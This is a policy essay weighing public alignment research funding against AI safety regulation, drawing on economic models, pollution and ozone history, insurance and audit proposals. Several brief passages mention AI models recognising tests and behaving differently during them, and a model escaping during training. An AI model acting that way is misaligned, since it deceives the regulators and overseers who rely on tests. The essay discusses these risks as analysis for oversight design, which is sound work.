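Governments can also weaken a rule before courts have tested it. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based largely on giving people notice, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the US Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

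California Governor Gavin Newsom, by contrast, has signed two bills to strengthen safeguards since the attack and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### Developers abroad

If one of the three developers in the earlier example is in a country that ignores the rule, the rule can at best lower the total risk to 13.6 percent. Clark and Hadfield add that governments may avoid regulating their own companies for fear of falling behind other countries, so one country's refusal to apply the rule can discourage others from adopting it.

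A large market's rules have some influence beyond its borders. The EU's law applies to models sold in Europe wherever their developers are based, and few companies would want to lose those customers. Such rules have less influence over a model that a company or government keeps for its own use.

Export controls on AI chips can reach foreign developers more directly. Congress is considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and on letting Chinese developers use them remotely. Such controls have recently proved hard to apply. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers had also been able to rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole the department addressed only in November.

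Export controls on chips could slow foreign developers, which might make a domestic limit on the pace of AI development easier to accept. But even perfect controls would not make those developers more careful, and they would leave alignment researchers abroad with fewer chips.

### How a weak rule can backfire

A rule aimed at the wrong company can make AI less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, consider a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical software. Both can work on safety, and they share the product's revenue.

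In a simplified version with invented numbers, the developer raises the model's safety from zero to s, and the specialist raises it from s to t. Each extra unit of work costs more than the last. The product earns 4t, which they split equally:

developer's profit = 2t − s²

specialist's profit = 2t − (t − s)²

Without a rule, each company does one unit of safety work. The product reaches a safety level of 2, and each company makes a profit of 3.

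Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 1.6, which is below its current safety level. The developer knows that the specialist will have to reach 1.6 even without the developer's help. If the developer stops its safety work, it saves 1 in costs and loses only 0.8 in revenue, so it stops. The specialist then has to do all the work and does only enough to meet the legal minimum, which leaves the product less safe than it was before the rule.

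| Rule | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Specialist must reach 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 and specialist 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

With these numbers, a minimum below 1.5 has no effect, and one between 1.5 and 2 makes the product less safe. A stronger rule on the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the developer leaves so much of the work to the specialist that the specialist makes no profit and might abandon the product.

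When strong rules apply to both companies, the product is safer and both make more money than they do without regulation. Left alone, each does too little safety work because it pays for its own work but gets only half of the resulting revenue. Under the rules, each company can count on the other to do its share.

In the full model, the companies negotiate the split after they learn the rules. Laufer and colleagues still find that weak rules on specialists alone can backfire in a wide range of cases, provided the developer would have done some safety work voluntarily and the specialist makes a profit. In one example with three specialists, a minimum standard for the specialists made two of the three products less safe. Adding a standard for the developer prevented this.

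The economic model, in which safer products earn more, applies best to faults that customers care about. The claim that regulation will make everyone richer is therefore less convincing for catastrophic risks. A developer also cannot cut back its work on catastrophic risk if it does none. If an AI model escapes during training, rules for hospitals and banks apply too late to help. To lower catastrophic risk, a rule has to bind the company that trains the model, as SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models do.

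## What research funding and regulation achieved in other industries

Alignment grants and AI safety laws are too new for anyone to compare their results. But governments have used both research funding and binding rules against older dangers, and in a few cases it is possible to at least partly separate their effects.

### Scrubbers for power plants

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which causes much of the world's acid rain and contributed to the deadly smogs of Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948 and London in 1952. A power plant can capture most of the gas with a scrubber, which brings the exhaust into contact with a material that binds the gas, such as wet limestone. Engineers built the first commercial scrubbers in Britain in 1926. Yet in 1971, sixteen years after the US government began funding research on the problem, only three scrubbers were operating at American power plants.

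In 1970 Congress ordered national limits on sulphur dioxide in the air, and in 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency capped emissions from new plants. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) uses patents to trace how inventors responded. They filed at most four relevant patents a year before 1970 and at least 76 a year afterwards. Earlier federal laws, which mostly funded research and had little enforcement, had produced no such jump.

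Taylor and colleagues also tested how much of the variation in patenting each kind of government action explains. Laws and standards, together with a serious but unsuccessful attempt to pass a new law in 1987, explain 39 percent, compared with 4 percent for public research spending.

Those percentages probably overstate the effect of regulation. The test counted a rule as active in the years when inventors were likely to be responding strongly to it, and choosing those years required more judgement than recording spending. Companies own most of the patents, so a government laboratory that published its findings could have helped inventors without appearing in the count. The timing is stronger evidence for regulation's effect, because fifteen years of public research had passed with hardly any patents.

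Even the prospect of a rule increased patenting, which peaked in 1988, when the industry expected Congress to require pollution controls at existing plants. Congress did not pass the law until 1990, and plants needed far fewer scrubbers to comply with it than manufacturers had hoped.

### What the public research contributed

In 1972 the EPA paid for three large prototype scrubbers at the Shawnee power plant, which belonged to a federal electricity company. Taylor and colleagues call this test site key to the scrubber design that power plants now use around the world. By law, the EPA could base its emissions limit only on adequately demonstrated technology, and electricity companies were suing on the grounds that scrubbers did not qualify. To prove that scrubbers worked, the agency greatly increased its research spending, which peaked in 1975.

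From 1973 it also funded a conference where plant operators, manufacturers and scientists could exchange information. The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed strongly agreed that this conference was essential to the technology's development. Public research was therefore far more useful than one would guess from the 4 percent figure, but much of its value came after the law had given companies a reason to buy scrubbers.

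Much of the progress came from using scrubbers. Early ones clogged so badly that workers sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Operators gradually learned the chemistry, and power companies began to hire chemical engineers or train specialists. Records from 88 plants indicate that the cost of running a scrubber fell by 17 percent each time the total electricity generated by plants with scrubbers doubled. The cost of building a new scrubber for the same job halved in about twenty years. Researchers could not have gained this experience in a laboratory, and few power companies would have had any reason to gain it without regulation.

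### Inventing what the rule rewards

The details of a rule affect what people invent. In 1979 the EPA required new coal-fired power plants to remove 70 to 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide. Cleaning coal before burning it removes less than 30 percent of the sulphur, so inventors largely abandoned that approach.

Before 1990, a power plant that had to remove 90 percent of its sulfur dioxide gained nothing by removing 95 percent. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) found that patents from that period made scrubbers cheaper to run, but found little evidence that they increased the amount of pollution captured. The 1990 law introduced tradable permits, so a plant could sell a permit for each extra ton it captured. Patents from the 1990s improved capture as well as cost, although the number of patents did not rise.

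Taylor and colleagues give permit trading less credit. They point out that the best scrubbers already captured 95 percent by 1989, and that most of the gains in cost and performance came before trading began. Both findings could be right if the earlier improvements in capture came from stricter standards and operating experience rather than patented inventions.

They also warn against a policy they call "RD&D and wait", in which a government pays for research, development and demonstration but requires nothing of polluters until the technology is mature. Their evidence suggests that the technology may then take a very long time to mature. They recommend funding research and regulating at the same time.

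### Six ways to cut emissions

An economic model can estimate, within its assumptions, what would happen if a government relied on research money alone, which the history of scrubbers cannot show. In *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, Fischer and Newell (2008) compared six ways of cutting carbon dioxide emissions from American power plants. They set each policy at whatever strength would reduce total emissions by 4.8 percent, then compared the costs. In their model, companies can do research on renewable energy during the first five years and use the results during the next twenty.

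| Policy | Emissions cut, first 5 years | Emissions cut, next 20 years | Cost relative to an emissions price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on emissions | 4.2% | 5.0% | 1 |
| Limit on average emissions per unit of electricity | 3.9% | 5.1% | 1.41 |
| Tax on electricity from fossil fuels | 3.7% | 5.1% | 1.61 |
| Minimum share of renewable electricity | 2.9% | 5.3% | 2.04 |
| Subsidy for renewable electricity | 2.9% | 5.3% | 2.47 |
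| Subsidy for renewable energy research | 0.4% | 5.9% | 12.49 |

A price of $7 per ton of carbon dioxide cuts emissions in several ways. Power companies burn less coal and more gas, customers use a little less electricity because it costs more, and renewable energy becomes more competitive. Companies also do more research, since a better wind turbine is worth more. Each of these changes can stay small, which keeps the total cost low.

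A research subsidy gives nobody a reason to burn less coal today, so it can cut emissions only by making renewable energy cheap enough to displace fossil fuels without other help. This requires the government to pay 88 percent of research costs, and research rises to about 41 times its normal level. Electricity then becomes cheaper, so people use slightly more of it, which works against cutting emissions.

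The research subsidy came last in every variation that Fischer and Newell tried, costing between 3.5 and 44 times as much as an emissions price. It did best when companies could capture only a quarter of the benefit of their own research, because a subsidy then corrects a larger shortfall in research.

Research funding looks much better when combined with other policies. If the government pays half the cost of research and gives renewable power a small early subsidy, the emissions price needed to achieve the same cut in emissions falls from $7 to $4.50. The package brings a small economic gain of about $40 million a year, even before counting climate benefits, whereas the $7 price alone costs $240 million. The gain comes from worthwhile research that companies had neglected because of spillovers. Most of the emissions cut still comes from the price, since the research subsidy alone would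 reduce emissions by only 1.4 percent at this level.

Fischer and Newell modelled a modest cut in emissions from gradual improvements to existing technology. They think research money would probably matter more for a deep cut that required a breakthrough. Alignment may well require a breakthrough, so the figure of 12.49 is a poor guide to the cost of alignment grants. The reason behind the figure is more relevant. If a subsidy leaves the harmful option as profitable as before, the safe option has to win on price and performance alone.

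### When research follows the larger market

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) takes a longer view and is more optimistic about research policy. In its model, scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology. Dirty technology starts out more advanced and has a larger market, so improving it earns more. Scientists therefore choose it, which widens its lead and makes it more attractive to later scientists. Without government action, this continues until the environment collapses.

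The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax with research subsidies. The tax makes today's polluters pay for their pollution. A high enough tax could also persuade scientists to switch to clean technology, but it would have to be higher than today's pollution justifies, and people would give up more energy than necessary in the meantime. A subsidy can redirect the scientists without that loss.

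The longer scientists wait to switch from dirty to clean technology, the wider the gap between the two grows and the longer it takes to close. Suppose dirty technology is twice as productive as clean, and whichever one the scientists work on improves by 2 percent a year. If they all switch to clean technology now, it catches up in 35 years. If they switch ten years from now, dirty technology will be 2.4 times as productive by then, and clean technology will need another 45 years to catch up, for a total of 55.

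*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion et al.) examines car patents across 80 countries. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Companies also tended to keep working on whatever they had worked on before.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that a research subsidy alone could prevent disaster if clean technology can readily replace dirty technology, although it would cost more than the best mix of policies. The subsidy might be temporary, because scientists would eventually choose to work on clean technology without it. This result differs from Fischer and Newell's because they look for the cheapest way to make a fixed cut within 25 years, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues let improvements build up indefinitely. A government with plenty of time can therefore rely more on research.

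### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. CFCs were cheap to replace in spray cans because a pump could spray the contents instead, and the United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978. Refrigerators and air conditioners needed a different chemical.

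Some manufacturers began looking for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much, and there was little sign that regulation would make anyone buy them. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required wealthy countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Within a decade, production and consumption of CFCs had fallen by more than 80 percent.

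The Montreal Protocol increased research on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, although people often attribute its success to companies already having substitutes. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, searched patents and scientific articles for the 14 chemicals that experts considered the best candidates. Few patents or articles mentioned them before 1987, and the number was not rising. The treaty increased patents on the substitutes by about 400 percent and articles by 500 percent, relative to a group of air pollutants that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. A second method of comparison gives smaller increases of 135 and 180 percent, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

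Dugoua finds that patents increased gradually, and that the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had made their discoveries earlier and kept them secret until the treaty made them valuable, they should have rushed to file patents in 1987, before a competitor did.

The popular story is partly right, though. Chemists had known for decades that most of these molecules existed, and they knew that a good substitute should resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine. One candidate was already in large-scale production. But companies did not know how toxic the chemicals were, how to make them cheaply, or how to redesign equipment to use them, and the treaty gave them a reason to find out.

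Companies apparently paid for most of this themselves. Dugoua knows of no grant or subsidy programme for CFC substitutes, and for-profit organisations received more than 96 percent of the patents. Patent counts would leave out some public contributions, such as university studies of how the new chemicals behave in the atmosphere. Scientific research had also revealed the danger, and without it there would have been no treaty.

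The first limit was deliberately modest, and companies thought they could meet it with enough investment. As research made substitutes cheaper, governments agreed to a complete ban in the amendments of 1990 and 1992. A government can sometimes regulate before a solution is finished, as long as it can start with a limit that companies can meet and tighten it later.

### The long wait for airbags

The main difficulty with airbags was adoption. Public research, including the US Air Force's rocket sled experiments in the 1940s and 1950s, had helped establish what a body can survive in a crash. The Department of Transportation first proposed requiring airbags in 1969, and General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with them in the mid-1970s before it stopped offering them. Airbags worked, but they raised the price of a car, and manufacturers doubted that customers would pay for them.

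The rule took almost three decades to reach every new car.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The department proposes requiring inflatable restraints |
| 1972 | A federal court sends the rule back because it does not specify the test dummy precisely enough |
| 1977 | The government orders automatic crash protection, starting with 1982 models |
| 1981 | A new administration cancels the order |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rules that the government had not justified the cancellation |
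| 1984 | A new rule phases in either airbags or automatic seat belts |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year |

By 1991 several manufacturers were already advertising airbags, so the final law may mainly have completed a change that customers had begun to want. But most manufacturers had made little effort to sell airbags until the 1984 rule forced them to install some kind of automatic protection. The case shows the limits of funding research, because a method that works can go unused for years. Regulation was also slow, since manufacturers' lawsuits and a change of government delayed the rule even though some cars already had airbags.

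The 1972 decision is particularly relevant to AI. The judges accepted that the government could require technology that manufacturers had not yet perfected, but they objected to the crash-test dummies, because two laboratories using different dummies could reach different results for the same car. Better dummies removed that objection, but the choice of dummy still mattered. Manufacturers designed early airbags to protect an average-sized man not wearing a seat belt, and the force of those airbags killed some children and small adults. Later rules also required tests with smaller dummies.

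### Measuring alignment

Because an instrument in a chimney can measure sulphur dioxide, the EPA could set a limit of 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units of heat from the fuel and let companies decide how to meet it. Inventors could also tell whether a new scrubber worked. No comparable instrument exists for alignment, so a regulator cannot set a limit on misalignment and let developers decide how to meet it.

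A regulator could require models to pass particular tests instead. Judging by the scrubbers, companies would then look for the cheapest way to pass, even if it made the models no safer in other respects. A model may also learn to recognise a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do this, keeping emissions low only under official test conditions. Researchers exposed the deception by measuring the exhaust on the road, but nobody yet has an equivalent test for a model that hides its goals.

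Public research could therefore give AI regulation a way to measure compliance, which the ozone treaty hardly needed. The closest parallels are the crash dummies and the Shawnee test site, which gave regulators evidence that could stand up in court.

### Known solutions and unsolved problems

The engineers who worked on scrubbers and CFC substitutes knew roughly what a solution would look like. A scrubber had already worked in London, and chemists could list the promising molecules. The rules then made companies do years of difficult but fairly ordinary engineering. None of these cases shows that a rule can make companies solve a problem when nobody knows whether a solution exists.

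Some AI safety work resembles scrubber engineering. Developers already know how to isolate a model during tests, monitor what it does and protect its files from theft. Monitoring adds a computing cost, about 20 percent at OpenAI. If a rule required every developer to monitor its models, and this cost fell as fast as the cost of running scrubbers did, three doublings of experience would reduce it to about 11 percent. The cost might not fall that fast, but the rule would give developers a reason to try to reduce it.

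The theory of how training shapes a model's goals is less like this work. If a rule required a developer to solve such a problem before continuing, the developer could invest heavily and still fail. The rule might reduce the danger anyway by stopping the developer, just as a coal plant that cannot meet its emissions limit has to close. But it would not necessarily produce the missing science, so public funding matters more for this kind of work than it did for CFC substitutes.

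Whether support has to be permanent may depend on how well aligned systems can compete, which nobody knows. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a temporary policy is enough when clean technology can do almost everything that dirty technology does. If aligned AI is as capable and cheap as the alternatives, developers may keep choosing it after the subsidies end. If it stays slower or weaker, a developer that ignores alignment will always have an advantage that only a permanent rule can remove.

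### Less time and less room for error

The ozone layer thinned over many years, so governments could start with a modest limit and tighten it as the evidence improved. When early scrubbers clogged, their owners lost money, but engineers learned from the failures. AI developers can also learn from small accidents, but a catastrophe might leave nobody able to use what was learned. This makes it riskier with AI to wait for damage before regulating, or to rely on improving safeguards through use.

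Regulation took time to produce results even when it worked. Patents on CFC substitutes clearly increased about two years after the treaty, and the cost of building scrubbers took two decades to halve. The race in Gan's main scenario lasts 18 months. If progress is anywhere near that fast, a rule that works by encouraging invention could easily produce results too late, and so could a research grant. A requirement to use existing safeguards, or a limit on the pace of development, would not have to wait for an invention.

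The cases may also make regulation look better than it usually is. Economists study the ozone treaty because it is one of the few great successes of international environmental policy, and Dugoua notes that there has been minimal progress on climate change and species loss by comparison. The treaty also covered products that countries trade and customs officers can inspect. A government can train an AI model on its own territory and never sell it, so a threat to restrict trade would put less pressure on that government to comply.

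## How funding and rules support or displace each other

The United States could limit sulphur dioxide emissions because engineers could measure them. An AI regulator has much weaker measurement tools, so the state of safety research affects which duties it can enforce. Rules, in turn, can make developers pay for research they would otherwise neglect. A research programme may also make politicians more willing to regulate, or give them a reason to delay.

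### How detailed a rule can be

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues ask how precise a safety law should be. A broad law might tell developers to make their systems safe and secure, while a detailed one might tell them to test every model for dangerous abilities by a named procedure. Detailed rules are easier to enforce and give developers certainty, but they go out of date faster and encourage box-ticking. A regulator applying a broad principle has to judge what it requires in each case.

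They recommend starting with principles and close supervision, then adding detail as safety practices mature. At the time, much of the work on making models refuse harmful requests used human feedback, but newer research suggested that changing how a model internally represents harmful behaviour might work better. A law that required human feedback would have held developers to the older method and given them much less reason to look for a better one.

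How detailed a law on reporting faults should be depends on the kind of fault. Software companies have long rewarded outsiders for reporting ordinary faults, so a law could copy the usual terms, such as legal protection for the finder and a date after which the finder may publish. But nobody knows how to fix many of the faults specific to AI models, so publishing them on a fixed date might help attackers.

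Schuett and colleagues also assume that a regulator can judge a company's safety methods more easily than it can prescribe them. The assumption is plausible for computer security, where governments have decades of experience, but less certain for alignment, where Bowkis and colleagues warn that even experts may systematically misjudge the evidence.

American nuclear regulators, by contrast, started with concrete rules and later moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues think this order might suit AI if adequate safety measures existed, outsiders could develop new ones about as well as the companies can, and legal certainty was a priority. Public funding could help meet the first two conditions, and so make detailed rules sensible sooner. Such rules may already make sense for a few safeguards. For example, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a legislator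 could write that requirement in a sentence.

### Safety cases as a legal tool

A government can enforce a broad principle by requiring a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer then has to show that the project is safe enough, and the regulator can refuse permission if the argument has gaps. Without this requirement, a regulator that wants to stop a project generally has to show that it is dangerous. Schuett and colleagues suggest requiring a safety case before a developer deploys a new frontier model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers the decision to develop a system. It defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

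In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation for frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The company is working on a framework to codify its practices. To make such a framework binding, a legislature would have to name an authority to read the documents and give it the power to stop a run.

*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, summarises OpenAI's guidelines, some of which would be easy to turn into law. An inspector could check whether a company stores its agents' records in a form nobody can alter, or whether automated graders can see a model's reasoning. Other guidelines need more research first. OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested and setting thresholds that would block a training run, but a regulator could hardly enforce a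 threshold before researchers agreed on how to measure this recognition. The guidelines do not cover how people use a model after training.

Judging evidence of a model's safety is harder than collecting it. Suppose a developer claims that its model acts dangerously in fewer than one conversation in a million. To support this with 95 percent confidence from tests alone, the developer would need about three million representative conversations without a single failure. Even those would prove little if the model could tell it was being tested. A regulator therefore needs other kinds of evidence, such as analysis of the model's internal computations, and publicly funded research could help provide it.

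*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent". A law that required a complete safety case today could halt frontier training or, more likely, lead regulators to accept weak safety cases. Legislators could instead require documentation now and raise the standard later, much as governments tightened the ozone treaty.

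### Rules that make developers pay for research

A safety duty does not automatically lead to safety research. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice. The framework applies parts of the company's existing approach, which in some respects already went beyond the law. A company can write such a document without doing any new research.

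Rules for other industries may create more demand for secure and reliable AI. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, points out that AI companies need better security if they want to sell to regulated industries. A bank that answers to a regulator will want a reliable model, but it has little reason to pay for research on dangers that would not arise in its business.

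A government can target research more directly. The table compares five designs for doing this. Most of the examples come from other industries or voluntary schemes.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the research | How a developer could evade it | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers | Developers, according to computing power or revenue | A public funder | Move the taxed activity abroad or underreport it | US tax on each barrel of oil, which compensates victims of spills |
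| Required safety share of research budgets | Each developer | Mostly the developer | Relabel its spending | OpenAI's earlier voluntary pledge of a fifth of its computing power |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | The insurer | Insure itself through a subsidiary | US nuclear power |
| Audit duty | Usually the developer | Auditors and standards bodies | Hire a lenient auditor | White House accord, which is voluntary |
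| Public computing power on safety conditions | Taxpayers | The agency that sets the conditions | Use its own chips | Cybersecurity conditions on US military contracts |

### Levies and required budget shares

A levy suits research that no product depends on, because a public funder chooses the projects. However, it gives developers no reason to be careful if reckless and cautious ones pay the same rate. Trout makes a related criticism of the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel. The fund compensates victims but leaves moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. Trout thinks such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation. An AI levy that paid for research would avoid this moral hazard because it would cover nobody's losses. To reward caution as well, the government would have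 to charge careless developers more, which would require a way to measure carelessness.

Requiring companies to devote a share of their research spending to safety leaves them more choice over which research to do. Schuett and colleagues suggest that government safety institutes could name the main research areas and perhaps how much developers should spend on them. Companies, universities and civil society would then decide how to do the work. Schuett and colleagues would keep this duty fairly general because experts disagree about which research matters most. They think a law could be more specific about giving outside researchers access to models.

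A developer might meet a spending target through accounting. Suppose it spends $9 billion on capability research and $1 billion on safety research, and a new law requires safety to make up a third of the total. The developer could comply by keeping its capability research and spending another $3.5 billion on safety. It could also comply without changing any of its work, by reclassifying $7 billion of capability research as product engineering, which would leave $2 billion of capability research and $1 billion of safety research. A duty to publish the safety research would make this easier to detect, since outsiders could see what the money had paid for.

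### Compulsory insurance

Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, proposes requiring frontier developers to insure themselves against specific catastrophes. An insurer that has to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. It can inspect developers, charge more for riskier behaviour, refuse to cover a company that lacks certain safeguards, or pay for safety research. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because insured developers have less reason to be careful, so it makes AI safer only if the insurers' efforts outweigh that loss of caution.

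An insurer that covers the whole industry has more reason to pay for research than one that covers a single developer. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a $2 billion claim. An insurer that covers all five expects to pay $100 million a year in claims. If research costing $60 million halves the risk, the insurer saves $50 million a year and recovers the cost in just over 14 months. An insurer that covers only one developer saves $10 million a year, and a rival could use the findings to offer that developer a cheaper policy. Trout cites evidence from other markets that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses.

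Trout therefore wants a law that would produce a single specialised insurer. The law would require a few developers each to buy perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophic risks. Trout expects the ordinary insurance market to fail much above $500 million. Developers could then form a mutual, an insurer that they own together, or the government could force insurance companies to cover the risk jointly. Trout prefers a mutual because it would return surpluses to the developers, letting them profit from research that reduces claims.

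If the law required only about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, insurers could wait for claims before studying the risk closely. The largest developers would avoid outside scrutiny by using captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout would bar them from using captives.

American nuclear power offers a precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the insurance that plants must carry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and sets premiums partly according to what it finds. Plant operators have also formed a mutual insurer. But nuclear engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than anyone understands how a highly capable AI system might. Trout finds that insurers have fairly accurately priced known risks that they could not measure precisely. Terrorism and Covid-19 business closures caught them unprepared,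 although governments did not foresee those either.

A single insurer could even oppose research. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company's precautions against normal practice in its industry. If research raises that standard, developers that fail to meet it may lose more lawsuits, which the insurer would have to pay for. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm no matter how careful it was.

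The limit on cover also means that an insurer that owes at most $2 billion has no financial reason to treat a $2 trillion disaster as worse than a $2 billion one. It would pay nothing after human extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim. Trout expects insurance to support work on controlling untrustworthy AI agents and testing for dangerous abilities, which would help with smaller disasters too. Governments would still need grants and direct regulation for dangers that matter only at the largest scale.

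### Audits and conditions on public money

Requiring audits mainly creates demand for better tests. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Auditors can check compliance from records and staff interviews, but judging whether the plan is adequate requires much of the science that is still missing. The paper also proposes that governments subsidise independent testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. A subsidy could make them less dependent on fees from the companies they examine.

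The government can also influence companies through its own spending. Winter and Bullock suggest making good security a condition of federal grants and contracts, as the Defense Department already does with its contractors' cybersecurity. An agency could similarly offer public computing power only to developers that meet safety standards or publish their safety research. Universities and small companies might accept, but a frontier developer with its own data centres could refuse. Jensen and colleagues also found in their model that subsidised computing power can make a race more dangerous if the recipient is only somewhat more careful than its rivals.

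Kraprayoon proposes a different exchange, in which companies would give computing credits and access to their models to a public research consortium. In return, government-funded researchers would work on the companies' problems, and the companies would get early access to the results and the right to use them commercially. This could give outside researchers the access they lack. But companies might steer the work towards their own products, and a company that disliked the findings could stop taking part.

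### Spending while regulation is blocked

Governments may be able to fund alignment research when they cannot pass regulation. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, March 2025) proposed that governments greatly increase spending on alignment while stricter regulation was unlikely. Fox cites a 2024 survey in which 75 percent of American adults preferred safe development to a race for the most powerful AI, but he thought too few people cared enough to put the subject on the political agenda. Research on threats to national security is cheap by comparison and less likely to divide the parties. Countries without frontier developers could contribute too.

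Fox estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. He calculated that 11 countries with existing or planned AI safety institutes could raise this almost tenfold by adding 1 percent of their public research budgets. These countries produce about $60 trillion a year. Fox assumed that they spend 3 percent of that on research and that governments pay a fifth, which makes 1 percent of the public share $3.6 billion. US agencies could make a small start without a new law by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research money to security and reliability, as Kraprayoon suggests.

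Fox does not assume that alignment is solvable. If a large, well-funded effort failed, politicians would at least learn how hard the problem was before deciding what to allow. This is a good argument for funding, provided that somebody defines in advance what would count as failure, because otherwise researchers can always ask for more time.

Fox expected a "wake-up moment" within one to three years, after which the public would demand action. The Hugging Face attack came 16 months later and led to lawsuits and new bills, so his forecast has held up well. The timing also shows how little time this strategy leaves for research, since the Alignment Project had announced its first grants only five months before the attack.

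Fox warns that AI companies may use quiet periods to make themselves harder to regulate, for example by becoming important to the economy or working closely with the military. Yet he suggests that countries without frontier models could get access to them in return for contributing to the fund. A government that relied on that access would have a reason not to anger the companies providing it.

### Building the ability to regulate

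Winter and Bullock would spend public money mainly on the state's ability to regulate. They argue that within ten years AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, that nobody knows exactly what dangers it would bring, and that competent institutions take years to build. They therefore want governments to hire experts, test models and set up secure ways to share information now, but to avoid costly restrictions until the dangers are better understood. Given the stakes, they would accept a 95 percent chance that the money spent on a particular measure would be wasted.

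Winter and Bullock support requiring companies to report safety information, submit to audits and protect whistleblowers, because these duties would place little burden on the companies. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that, by their account, would have made about five companies send one email every few months.

They want to avoid a detailed law that legislators cannot easily correct. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its advanced reasoning system. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature.

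Winter and Bullock also suggest rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. For instance, a law could require a developer to isolate any model that can break into well-defended computers without help. Legislators would not need to predict when such a model will arrive, but somebody would need a reliable test for the ability.

Conditional rules would help with a weakness in the strategy, which is that a government could have excellent staff and information and still lack the legal power to stop a dangerous project. Winter and Bullock warn that governments may miss the best time to act if they start building expertise only when the danger is obvious. Waiting that long to start legislating carries the same risk, as the long wait for the American airbag rule showed.

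Broader emergency powers would allow faster action, but Winter and Bullock leave them out because a government could use them to punish its opponents. They accept that officials may use new powers too readily, and they rely on elected politicians to supervise those officials. People who expect a sudden loss of control over AI will find their proposal too cautious, while people who mainly fear government abuse may think even the reporting duties go too far.

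### Whether grants postpone rules

Research funding can also substitute for regulation. A minister can answer public concern by announcing a fund, which is easier than passing a law that powerful companies oppose. Developers can argue that legislators should wait for the results, and people may never all agree that alignment research is finished. Writing about the history of scrubbers, Taylor and colleagues warned against the same approach of paying for research while requiring nothing of polluters.

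The Federation of American Scientists, which published Kraprayoon's memo, also warned in September 2026 that if governments let voluntary commitments replace law indefinitely, the result could be a decade of promises and no enforceable accountability. Private oversight might have a similar effect. Trout accepts that successful insurers could discourage governments from developing their own expertise, but notes that insurers have sometimes campaigned for stricter rules, such as mandatory airbags.

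It is hard to tell whether grants have delayed any AI law. The European Union funds research and also imposes binding duties on frontier developers. Britain spends far more on its safety institute than the United States does, yet neither country had a national law on frontier AI in September 2026. If research funding were the main obstacle to regulation, one might expect the United States to have regulated before Europe. These three cases are weak evidence, though, because the governments differ in many other ways.

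### Britain's grants and its missing bill

Britain is a natural test case because it leads the Alignment Project and still had no frontier AI bill in September 2026, 14 months after launching the fund. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that, at the launch, the government called alignment an urgent technical challenge and said solving it would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also spoke of protecting the public from the most serious risks. None of these statements presents the fund as a reason to do without a law.

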